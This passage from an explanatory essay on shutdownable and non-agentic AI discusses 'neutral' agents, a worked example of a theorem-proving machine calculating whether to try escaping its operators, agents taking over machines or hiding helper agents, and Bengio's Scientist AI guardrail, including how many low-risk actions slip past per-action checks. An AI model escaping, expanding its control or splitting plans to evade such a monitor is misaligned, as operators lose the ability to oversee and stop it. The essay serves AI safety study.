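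They also report that the "training tax" was small, but this doesn't contradict Thorstad. The tax is the extra training needed, and they measured usefulness by how well an agent did for the length of run it had chosen. An agent that chooses the short run and collects its single coin gets full marks. They acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to what people usually mean by "useful".

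Neutrality is worth the lost performance only if it prevents at least as much expected harm. If it halved the 10 units of expected harm, it would be worth up to 5 units of lost performance. Thorstad suspects that people accept large losses in performance because they overestimate the harm.

A bigger limitation of neutrality, for the question of expansion, is that the agent still wants more paperclips in a run of any given length, so it still has a reason to take over more machines. A reply under the LessWrong version of *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes a similar point about creating helper agents, but adds that a neutral agent won't give anything up to hide them merely to avoid shutdown, so people would probably notice.

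Neutrality also seems to remove a deterrent. Suppose the many-theorem machine will run for either one day or ten. If it stays, it proves 10 theorems in one day or 100 in ten. If it spends the first day trying to leave, it proves none that day, and its operators have a 99.9% chance of catching it, in which case they would switch it off that evening. If they miss it, it proves 10,000 theorems by the tenth day. Trying to leave therefore yields an expected 10 theorems. If the operators are very likely to let the machine finish the ten days, staying yields nearly 100, so an ordinary maximiser stays.

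A neutral agent that gives short and long runs equal weight ignores the odds of being switched off. If it leaves, it proves 10 fewer theorems in a short run and 9,900 more in a long one, so it tries to leave. Its operators would need a penalty that kept it running, such as limiting it to one theorem a day. Leaving would then be worth about 19 theorems in a ten-day run, compared with 100 for staying.

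### Capable systems that are not agents

It may be simpler to build a system with no goals to constrain. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each with a bounded task, instead of one agent with plans of its own. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer.

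If the sealed computer ran such a system, the operator could ask how likely a conjecture was to be true, or whether a proof was valid. More processors would improve the answers, but the system would have no goal that better answers would advance, so it would be contented in the sense used here.

However, Tarsney thinks we will probably choose to build increasingly agentic systems, because software that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. If a programming job takes 1,000 steps and somebody spends a minute approving each one, the approvals take nearly 17 hours. Turning a question-answering system into an agent may also take little work, since a user could add the kind of scaffolding that already turns language models into agents.

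This objection shows that building a non-agent wouldn't stop other people from building agents, but not that the non-agent itself would be unsafe. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. If the harm is 1,000 units and blocking a useful action loses 5 units of benefit, the guardrail should block anything with more than a 0.5% chance of causing the harm. But an agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.4% chance, would pass every check and still have about a 98% chance of causing the harm at least once. The guardrail would therefore have to assess the risk of whole plans as well as single actions.
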